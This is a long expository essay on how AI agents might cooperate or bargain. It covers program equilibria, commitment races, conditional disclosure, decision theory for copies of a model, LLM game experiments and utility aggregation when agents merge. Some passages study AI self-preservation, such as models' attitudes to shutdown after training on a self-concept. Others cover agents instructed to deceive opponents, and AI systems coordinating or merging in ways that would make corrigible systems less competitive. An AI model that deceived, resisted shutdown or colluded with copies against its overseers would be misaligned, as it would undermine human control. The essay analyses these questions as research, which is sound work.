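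Agents may not need to reveal a whole program at once. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The players, Red and Blue, take turns adding permanent lines to their programs. Each line tells the program to cooperate with probability 40% and otherwise go on to the next line. A program that runs out of lines defects. If Red adds a line and Blue refuses to add one, Blue gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would get if both cooperated. Stopping later also leaves a player worse off than continuing, so both keep adding lines until they are almost certain to cooperate.

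### Proving private information

Agents that can prove what they know could avoid some of the wars in the previous section. In the example where B was equally likely to be weak or strong, A would win with probability 0.9 against a weak B and 0.1 against a strong one. Suppose B can now prove how strong it is. A strong B would do so and could settle for 0.9 of the prize, more than the 0.8 it expects from war. If B offered no proof, A would infer that it was weak, and B could settle for 0.1, more than the 0 it expects from war. A would average 0.5 from these settlements, more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting.

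Sometimes an agent cannot prove one thing without revealing another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could let its rival's inspectors assess its army. The inspectors would also discover a weak point, where the rival could then launch a sneak attack, so the country refuses the inspection. If the rival thinks the country is probably weak, the two go to war whenever the country is actually strong.

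In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, conditional disclosure, each agent reveals its private information only to agents whose commitments already bind them to the agreed settlement. If an agent submits a different commitment, the others punish it and tell it nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such commitments can produce any efficient outcome in equilibrium if each agent, knowing its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. These outcomes include the trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved impossible for buyers and sellers who can only report their values.

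The theorem assumes that agents cannot fake a disclosure, can make their commitments conditional on each other's, and share a source of randomness. It also assumes a common prior, so it doesn't cover agents that start with different beliefs about who would win a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on cooperation and wrote in 2023 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities.

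### Two demands that add up to too much

All these theorems show that a good outcome is available in equilibrium, but not that rational agents will choose it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction "requires substantial coordination", since the players punish each other unless both name exactly the same plan. In Yudkowsky's example, the designer of the nanosystems offers the checker half the universe, but the theorems are equally consistent with an offer of a tenth, if that is still more than the checker could secure by reporting the design.

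The clash over incompatible demands in the previous section could therefore still happen. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide, each binds itself to demand 4 or 6, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. If each thinks the other is 70% likely to demand 4, demanding 6 has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, while demanding 4 guarantees only 4. Both therefore demand 6 and get nothing.

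More accurate beliefs would not necessarily solve the problem. If each agent demands 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 otherwise, and both know this, each expects 4 from either demand and has no reason to change. They still both demand 6 in one case out of nine.

Reading each other's code doesn't remove the problem either, because each agent has to choose its program before it can read the other's final version. If the agents could keep rewriting their programs after reading, each would want to be the one that stopped at 6 and left the other to adjust. As Clifton puts it, agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about others' commitments, however good they are at making and disclosing their own.

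### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when agents see the advantage of committing first. It focuses on consequentialists, which Kokotajlo defines as agents that compare the options they now have without caring how those options came about. If A has irrevocably demanded 6, a consequentialist B will take 4, even if A created this situation deliberately, because the alternative is nothing.

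A and B therefore each gain by committing before the other does. Both have a reason to hurry, so they may commit when they know very little about each other, which is when their demands are most likely to clash. An agent may even have a reason to avoid learning about the other. If B reads A's code and finds a firm demand for 6, B's best response is to give in. But if A expects B to commit without looking, A has less reason to make that demand.

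Greater intelligence could help an agent in such a race foresee the danger and wait, or predict what the other agent will demand. But if others expect an agent to predict their demands accurately and then give in, they have more reason to make aggressive ones. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences would very probably avoid commitment races. Kokotajlo hopes that any AI system capable enough to be dangerous could also avoid them, but he does not think this is obvious.

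### Limiting the damage

Clifton suggests that agents could use nested conditional commitments. If their first commitments are incompatible, they move to a second round of bargaining, then a third if necessary. But if each agent expected to get 4 from a second round, demanding 6 in the first would carry no risk, and both would always do it. Reaching a later round would therefore have to reduce the agents' payoffs, or the agents would have to bind themselves to bargain in the first round as though it were the last. Their demands could also clash in every round.

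Safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2021, deal with this problem more directly. The agents, or the people they work for, agree to replace a destructive outcome with a less destructive one and otherwise bargain as before. In the example, they might agree that a clash will leave each with 1 unit instead of nothing, without having to agree on who should get 6. Neither can then end up worse off than without the agreement, whatever they demand, and both are better off if they clash.

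This works only if the agreement doesn't affect the agents' demands. If a clash leaves 1 unit instead of nothing, the expected payoff from demanding 6 rises from 4.2 to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. An agent would then demand 6 if it thought the other was more than 60% likely to demand 4, down from about 67%. Each agent must therefore choose its demand as if a clash would still destroy everything, and be able to verify that the other does too. Clifton notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose.

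Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. Developers would design an AI system to respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what its overseers value. A threatener could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and if the system refused, carrying out the threat would do no real harm. The threatener would have to believe that the system responds the same way to both kinds of threat. Otherwise, the threatener would go back to threatening what the overseers value.

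Better commitment abilities could also worsen outcomes before improving them. Clifton warns that agents able to make more credible threats may make more of them and end up carrying some out. He suggests that developers prepare instructions for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their AI systems.

### Could real AI systems do this?

Clifton argues that AGI systems might still fight over problems that disclosure and commitment could solve. Designing a more transparent successor may take time and resources, and a system that spent them could fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could inspect a rival or redesign themselves, and until then they might be little better than people at keeping agreements.

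The third reason could apply even to very advanced systems. A complex system's behavior in a conflict may depend on so many details that it can be predicted only by running computationally intensive simulations of the system. It might also be hard to verify that the system had disclosed everything relevant.

Paulson's comparison of source code to MRI scans raises a more immediate difficulty. Tennenholtz's program is a single rule that anyone can read. The code that runs a neural network may also be fairly short, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. An agent could have a complete copy of the weights and still be unable to prove that the network will keep a promise. It would also need to know that the network it inspected was the one making the decision. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing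 strategies or model code may be impractical and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

Agents could avoid some of these difficulties by handing a decision to a short program that they cannot override. Other agents would then need to understand only that program, not the network that wrote it. This would work best for narrow decisions, such as how many requests to send to a web service. It would be less useful for a promise never to attack, because the network could break that promise in ways the program doesn't control.

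### Language models that write and read strategies

Programs used to be poor at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received their opponents' source code. Attempts to analyse it failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and comments, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies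 that used randomness. The test was easier than FairBot's task, since FairBot has to predict how a program will respond to FairBot itself.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. Over ten stages, the agents rewrote their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately.

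The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules like tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

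Glass replaced code with short documents in ordinary English. In each encounter, one player controlled 60 units and could split them equally or take them all. A language model read both players' documents and decided which of the two the controlling player's strategy implied. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The winner, called Mirror, shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. When two other models repeated the judging, their decisions matched the original ones at least 96% of the time.

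When Mirror met itself, its text was consistent with both sharing and taking, as with the two FairBots, but here no theorem determined the outcome. The judging model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than the strategy. A different judge could in principle have chosen taking.

Even with every strategy visible, there was more than one equilibrium. One was for everyone to always take everything, since nobody could gain by switching alone. Two of the cooperative strategies also enforced incompatible norms about whom to punish. The first took from players that shared with exploiters, including those that shared with everyone. The second took from any player that would exploit someone who always shared, so the two strategies took from each other. In Glass's simulated populations, strong selection led to the first norm from about 80% of starting points and to the second from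 about 20%. The experiment also guaranteed that the judge would apply each strategy as written, but real agents would have to ensure that themselves.

Agents can make conditional commitments without reading each other's code if they both trust a third party. Tewolde and colleagues tested several arrangements, including a mediator that publishes its rule in advance and acts for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose a mediator for the two web agents cooperates for both if both delegate, and defects for one if only that one delegates. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If B acts alone, A does at least as well by delegating as by acting alone too. Mediators and binding contracts produced more cooperation among capable models than repetition or reputation did. Cooperation increased further in simulated populations where the more successful models spread. Mediators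 and contracts both need someone to carry out the rule or enforce the terms, and people already use both.

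## Copies of the same model

Copies of one model might cooperate without mediators or contracts, because each could predict the others by considering what it would do itself. A participant in the debate on *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* suggested that if AI progress were very fast, AI systems might coordinate very well because they would basically be the same system or close branches of it. Developers already run many instances of a model at the same time, so coordination between copies matters well before superintelligence.

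### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Suppose the two web agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma are exact copies with the same information, and both know it. They choose once, without communicating. Since they run the same computation on the same input, they will make the same choice, so each will get 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. Theorists disagree about whether they should cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories of how an agent should evaluate its options. In the table, p is the probability A assigns to B cooperating.

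| Theory | What the agent asks | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Which action would cause the best result? | 3p | 1 + 4p |
| Evidential | Which action would be the best news? | 3 | 1 |
| Functional | Which output of my decision procedure would give the best result? | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends defecting, as in the original calculation, because A's action has no effect on B's. This is true even if A is certain that B will match its choice, because the theory compares A's options with B's action held fixed.

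Under evidential decision theory, A should cooperate. If A learned that it had cooperated, it could infer that B had too, which would be better news than learning that both had defected.

Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but both must show 7336 because they are computing the same sum. An agent following the theory treats its decision as the result of a computation that its copy is also running, so it chooses the option that would be best for it if both copies chose the same way.

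The last two theories lead to different choices when a correlation doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Under the simplest form of evidential theory, a person should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional theory recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about the smoker's decision.

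David Lewis (1979) defended defection even between perfect copies. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* argued that the dilemma is equivalent to a puzzle about a predictor. A player receives a closed box and may also take a visible $1,000. The box contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000. Lewis would take the money, since the contents of the box don't depend on what the player does now. Replacing the predictor with a copy of the player gives the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Lewis would likewise defect. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had underrated the force of this comparison. He imagined an exact double in another half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and considered it as good as real causation for ensuring that something happens.

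Functional agents do better than causal agents when they meet their copies, but this doesn't settle the dispute. A defender of causal theory can say that the situation rewards irrational agents, as some say of the predictor puzzle. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what agents choose, however they reach the choice. A causal agent can also commit to cooperating if it knows in advance that someone will copy it, since committing before the copying would cause both copies to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about committing before the predictor acts.

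Under all three theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, so an agent that follows any of them counts as rational in the sense used here. The theories differ in which probability of B's cooperation the agent should use, so we cannot predict whether two copies will cooperate just from knowing that both are rational.

### Copies that are not quite exact

Copies of a language model rarely have identical inputs, and developers often add some randomness to their outputs. Suppose A thinks its choice will match B's with probability c, whichever choice A makes. Under evidential or functional decision theory, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3c and defecting has c + 5(1 − c), or 5 − 4c, so cooperating is better if c is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 80%, a figure that *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses as an example, the expected payoff is 2.4 for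 cooperating and 1.8 for defecting.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In Lewis's version, where defecting adds only $1,000 to a possible $1 million, the threshold is 50.05%, so the theories would disagree even if the copy were very poor.

An agent also has to know which other agents count as running its decision procedure. Two copies with different instructions might reason alike about this game, or the instructions might lead them to reason differently. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that functional decision theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality to determine which other decisions follow from an agent's own. Without one, two agents using functional decision theory could disagree about whether they are playing against a copy.

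### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter hoped that people could cooperate on similar grounds without being copies. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he described asking twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each person's choice applied to a game with each of the other nineteen, with the same payoffs as the web agents' but in dollars. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

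Hofstadter argued that if reason dictates an answer, every rational player will reach it, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The players should therefore ask only whether they prefer a world where everyone cooperates or one where everyone defects. He called players superrational if they reason this way, count on the others to do the same, count on the others to count on them, and so on.

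Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperated for reasons other than Hofstadter's argument, such as not wanting an international journal to name them as defectors. One friend came close to the argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, guessed that a third of the others would cooperate, and then defected to take advantage of them.

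*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* extends the argument from copies to all rational players. It argues that a different hair colour would be no reason to defect against a copy, since only the way the copy makes decisions matters, and concludes that two rational players are already copies in the relevant sense. But this assumes there is only one rational way to decide. If one player followed causal decision theory and the other functional decision theory, the functional player would have no reason to expect their choices to match, so both would defect. If causal decision theory were the one correct theory, all rational players would reason alike, but they would all defect.

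The argument is also clearest when everyone faces the same choice with the same payoffs. Fourny (2017) later formally defined superrationality for such symmetric games. It is unclear what "the same choice" would mean for a buyer and a seller.

Being identical helps more clearly in another of Hofstadter's games, which resembles a stag hunt with twenty players. Each player can push a button for a certain $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the players decide independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff only if each of the others is at least about 89% likely to hold back. Hofstadter worried that clever players would see this danger sooner, realise that the others saw it too, and rush to push. Exact copies following evidential or functional decision theory would hold back, because none of them can push unless all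 do, so they would simply compare $1,000 with $100.

### When copies need to do different things

Hofstadter also told a story in which sameness makes coordination harder. Two friends with identical taste in music learn that two concerts are on at the same time. Each wants to attend the better one and hear a trustworthy report of the other. But the more their tastes agree, the more certain they are to choose the same concert.

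Copies of the same model can fail to coordinate when they need to divide up work. Suppose two copies must cover two tasks, with one copy on each. If their reasoning is deterministic and nothing tells them apart, they will both pick the same task. More intelligence won't help, because any reasoning that leads one copy to choose the first task will lead the other to choose it too. Knowing that they are copies won't help either, because both would predict the collision and respond to it in the same way.

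Choosing at random helps only somewhat. Two copies that each toss a fair coin to choose between two tasks will pick different ones half the time. Four copies choosing among four tasks have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely combinations, and only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of them cover every task, so they succeed about 9% of the time. With ten copies and ten tasks, the chance is about 0.04%. These failures are often partial, since the four copies would cover about 2.7 tasks on average. But no other way of randomising that all the copies share would give them a better chance of covering every task, and a bias towards one task lowers that chance. Two copies that each choose the first task 90% of the time would pick different tasks only 18% of the time.

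In an extreme version, Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people can each claim a single billion-dollar prize, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims it. Superrational players would be sure to fail if they all claimed or all held back. Their best strategy would be for each to claim with probability 1/20, which would produce exactly one claim about 38% of the time. Each player would also have to hold back if the random draw went against them, and Hofstadter admitted that ordinary people might need a machine to make them do so.

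Giving each copy a different label removes the problem. If developers number the copies from 1 to 4, each can take the task with its own number. Independently designed agents might still choose different rules, because there are 24 ways to match the numbers to the tasks. Exact copies have an advantage here because they will choose the same rule and apply it to different numbers. Assigning roles works the same way, as does having a coordinator hand out tasks.

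Because the copies reason alike, messages help them coordinate only if the messages distinguish one copy from another. If two copies simultaneously announce "I'll take the first task" and then both switch to the second, they will collide again. But each could send a random number, and the copy with the lower number could take the first task. With numbers from 1 to a million, they would tie and have to try again only once in a million times. They could also claim tasks on a shared list, which would accept one copy's claim to a task and reject the other's.

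### Language models that know they are playing themselves

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) tested whether copies of a language model can coordinate without talking. They told each copy that the others were running the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. Each game lasted one round, and they varied the labels on the actions so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. They tested thirteen models in about 53,000 games.

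The two-player games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and an anti-coordination game, in which both players gain by choosing differently. A score of 0 meant the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both used the same strategy. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. In the web agents' game, for example, a score of 0.5 would mean an average payoff of 2 per player, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

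The two strongest models beat the baseline in nearly every kind of two-player game. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The remaining eleven were smaller models with open weights. Most of these scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and model size did not predict success.

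Anti-coordination was the hardest game for the smaller models. Several scored below −0.5, which suggests that their copies usually chose the same option. Gemma 3 12B was one of these, although it did well in games that reward matching. Sinishaw and colleagues give the same explanation as in the task-splitting example, that copies make the same choice when they reason identically and have no way to break the tie. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, did well in anti-coordination. Its copies are unlikely to have scored so high by using the same strategy, so something in the prompts or payoffs probably gave them different roles.

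The models performed much worse in teams. The researchers formed two teams of two or three copies, with payoffs that depended on how many members of each team chose each action. When there were three actions, nearly every model fell below the equilibrium baseline in nearly every kind of game. Even the two best performers clearly beat it only in a game where each team had to get enough members to choose a particular action. One possible reason is that an agent with a single partner has only one choice to predict, while a larger group can divide its choices in many ways. But Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so the poor results may be due more to the use of small models than to the team setting.

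In the two-player stag hunt, copies that both hunt stag score 1, although they have only reached the better of two ordinary equilibria. A positive score in the Prisoner's Dilemma does show cooperation that equilibrium play would exclude. But it doesn't show that the models cooperated because they were told they were playing a copy, since the study had no comparison group that wasn't told.

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four models played a public goods game for twenty rounds and were told they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. In the first two-player version, each model's opponent was always a different model, but being told they were playing themselves changed average contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10. When told this, three of the models tended to give less if their instructions favoured the common good and more if their instructions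 favoured their own payoff. The effect was smaller after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name.

When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together with instructions to favour the common good, they gave up to 2.5 points more if they knew they were playing with copies. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick with selfish instructions gave less when they knew. Functional decision theory would predict that selfish copies cooperate more when they know they are copies, so these models don't seem to follow it consistently. Long and Teplica found that the models rarely referred directly to playing against themselves in their written reasoning, and could not say why the models' behaviour changed.

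### The same weights and different goals

The experiments used copies with the same instructions, but companies often give copies different work. One copy of a model might negotiate for a buyer while another represents the seller. The copies have identical weights, but the buyer and seller want different prices, and each copy has information the other lacks. Even identical instructions can create conflict. If two copies are told to "finish my user's task as fast as possible", "my user" refers to a different person for each copy, and both may need the same computer.

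Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment about many uploaded copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory. The copies would share every memory from before the copying and would understand each other unusually well. Paulson's point that humans are very alike and still come into conflict applies less to exact copies than to systems trained in similar ways. But the copies would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences, and understanding each other would not give them the same interests.

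Brilliant people do not always favour peace. In *Help peer*, a 2026 essay on Alexander's Moloch, Goedecke recalls that von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union as soon as possible, for game-theoretic reasons. If two von Neumanns advised rival governments, each could predict that the other favoured striking first, and might see that as a reason to strike sooner.

Goedecke argues that intelligence does not protect AI agents from traps in which each does best by defecting. Agents that bargain for their own interests can be caught in these traps just as people can, and agents with no interests of their own serve people who can be caught. Goedecke thinks AI systems could avoid these traps only if there were a single extremely powerful agent, or if all copies of a model regarded themselves as one self and could not imagine having separate or conflicting goals.

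Goedecke expects neither. Hardware limits the size of a model but makes it cheap to run thousands of copies, so there will always be many agents. Developers could perhaps train copies to share an identity, but this might make them less useful if variety among them is valuable. It could also make them easier to deceive, because an outsider could pose as another copy and tell them what they supposedly already believe. Developers are mostly building agents that work individually or under a coordinator, rather than as parts of one mind.

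The claim that there are only two ways out seems too strong. Repetition, binding contracts and programs that read each other's code can all make cooperation worthwhile for agents with separate goals, and functional agents could cooperate with their copies for purely selfish reasons. Goedecke accepts that reputation and institutions can slow the race to the bottom, but agrees with Alexander that less restrained competitors eventually win. This argument gives a reason to doubt that the other remedies will last, but doesn't show that they can't work.

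Researchers can test whether current models regard their copies as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences. Fewer than 1% of the answers identified the other deployment as the model itself. Training versions of each model on only 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to could change this. Versions trained to identify with their weights described the other deployment as themselves in 70% of answers, compared with 80% for those trained to identify with their goal and 83% for those trained to identify with their preferences. Versions trained to identify with a single running process never did.

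The training also changed how the models valued their survival. Versions that identified with their weights approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. These same versions approved of an unrelated replacement 18% of the time. A model that sees its copies as itself may therefore yield to them more readily but resist everyone else more.

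These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and the copy always had the same objective. Goedecke's condition is harder to meet, because the copies would have to put their common identity ahead of different instructions. A model that identified with its weights would count a copy working for a rival company as itself, while one that identified with its goal would not. Hao and Ho did not test whether either would cooperate with such a copy. Cooperation may not require a shared identity. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that year that many AI instances, mostly of one model, had cooperated unprompted, and some gave up their own chance of completing a task to help the group.

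## What it takes for a group to be a single agent

Agents with different goals could also merge by building a new AI system that serves all of them, handing over everything they own to it and shutting themselves down. This is the most literal way for a group to become a single agent. It doesn't require the agents to be copies, to share an identity or to keep promises to each other for long.

### Trading or merging

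Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AI systems to cooperation between two companies. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has information the other lacks. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, which arise when managers and employees serve themselves instead of the company.

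Two AI systems could merge by creating a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and property to it. The new system would have no interests of its own, so it would create no lasting agency costs. The old systems would only have to check it while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing system is running.

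Dai concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent without rivals. Minds that couldn't merge but could modify themselves might each adopt the same combined goal and have a trusted third party check that they did. This might not produce a singleton, because once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to check them.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai described two consequences for people. First, AI systems that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This weakens the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the same laws protected people and kept the peace among the machines. Second, making a system corrigible, so that people can shut it down or change how it works, may put it at a disadvantage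 against systems that can merge freely, because it seems impossible for a corrigible system to merge with one that is not.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The mathematical case for adding up utility functions comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem, as Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set it out, has three premises:

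- Each member of the group maximises expected utility.
- The group's own preferences also maximise the expected value of some utility function.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If some members prefer one option and the rest are indifferent, the group prefers it too.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so everyone uses the same ones. Under these conditions, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with positive weights. For two members, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice,

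W = w_A U_A + w_B U_B

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with fruit. Suppose A and B both like bananas most and coconuts least, and each scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. A would like an apple, and B would like a strawberry. Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

1. On heads, A gets the apple and B gets the strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
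2. On heads, A gets the apple and B gets a coconut. On tails, A gets a coconut and B gets the strawberry.

A and B each have a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want in either gamble, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the group must be too. If the group assigns 0 to both getting coconuts, the value it assigns to satisfying both must equal the sum of the values it assigns to satisfying only A and satisfying only B. A's weight is the value the group assigns to A getting a banana while B gets a coconut. If A values an apple at 0.6, A is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, so the group must value A's apple at 60% of A's weight. B's weight works in the same way.

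Harsanyi's second premise is that the group already has the preferences of a rational agent. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) reaches a similar result without that premise. If the members have the same beliefs and can randomise between plans, any efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

An example shows why efficiency has this effect. Suppose the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker from Yudkowsky's example share two factories. The first can produce 6 tonnes of staples or 4 tonnes of paperclips, and the second can produce 4 tonnes of staples or 6 tonnes of paperclips. They bargain over each factory separately and end up making paperclips in the first and staples in the second. Neither decision looks wasteful by itself, because changing only that decision would make one of the two makers worse off. But they produce 4 tonnes of each product, when swapping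 the two products between the factories would give them 6 tonnes of each.

A single owner would not have made this mistake. Choosing paperclips in the first factory makes sense only if a tonne of paperclips is worth at least 1.5 times as much as a tonne of staples, and choosing staples in the second makes sense only if the reverse is true. A group that wastes nothing across all its decisions must trade off its members' interests at consistent rates, so it behaves as if it had one utility function.

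This is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that intelligent agents would act as one, and the group doesn't have to meet the unanimity conditions exactly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a group violates these conditions by at most some amount, its utility function differs from some weighted sum of its members' utility functions by at most half that amount. But these theorems describe a group that is already efficient or nearly so, and don't show that rational agents would become such a group.

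### Alice, Bob and the weather

The theorem does not hold if the members disagree about probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a crop between them tomorrow. Each values the whole crop at 1 and half of it at 0.5. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. If the robot splits the crop evenly, each gets 0.5. If it gives the whole crop to Alice when it rains and to Bob when it is dry, each expects 0.9. Both prefer the second plan, although neither cares about the weather itself.

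A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities would have no reason to look out of the window. With these values, it could still follow the second plan by luck, because if Alice and Bob had equal weights, every division would score the same and the robot could use the weather to break the tie. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) rules this out with a cake that is worth 30 to whoever gets all of it and 20 to anyone who gets half. In that paper, they disagree about what colour the robot will see, but the example works just as well with the weather.

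| Robot's rule | What it does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's weight is below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Alice's weight is above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Follows the weather | Gives it to Alice if it rains, Bob if it is dry | 27 | 27 |

With any fixed weights, at least one person expects less than under the weather plan. This is true even at a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot is indifferent between two actions, because one person can then expect at most 20.

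Critch and Russell worked out that an efficient robot instead starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability that person had given to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action will serve that person.

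In effect, the robot settles a bet between its owners. Suppose that each day Alice expects rain with a probability of 90% and Bob with 10%. After five rainy days in a row, Alice's weight would be 59,049 times Bob's. Bob would have agreed to this in advance because he thought such a run had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, but afterward he would want to change the robot's goal. Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind depend on people's willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. An AI system that had already handed everything to a successor could not back out.

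Mongin (1995) proved a more general result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Suppose each member maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and the group must also maximise expected utility, using a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. If the group respects unanimity, and its two members have different utility functions but agree about at least one choice, their probabilities must be identical. With weaker versions of the unanimity condition, a solution can exist, but it amounts to a dictatorship in which only one member counts.

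The reason is that the robot's weights change with the weather. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the robot has to count Alice nine times as much as Bob when it rains and a ninth as much when it is dry. A single utility function counts them in the same proportion in both cases. The two proportions can match only if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, or if one of them has a weight of zero. Giving up expected utility wouldn't help much, because *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) found a similar impossibility for a wide class of other theories of choice under uncertainty.

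Alice and Bob can therefore still merge, but the result is an odd kind of single agent. Critch shows that the robot acts like one decision-maker that is unsure whether to adopt Alice's beliefs and goals or Bob's. When one person's beliefs predict correctly, the robot treats that as evidence for that person's goals too. Predicting well doesn't make someone more deserving, and Critch calls this reading "a bit unnatural".

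### Would rational agents still disagree?

One could reply that rational agents would not hold such different beliefs for long. Alice and Bob would ask each other the reasons for their forecasts, and their estimates would converge. If they had a common prior, Aumann's theorem would rule out any disagreement that both knew about, and Harsanyi's theorem would then apply.

Critch and Russell accept that people's beliefs change when they learn what others think. Their result applies to any disagreement that remains once Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and neither wants to update further. They could still disagree because they started from different priors or because they haven't finished sharing what they know. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower weight in return for Bob's information, so information could become part of the bargain.

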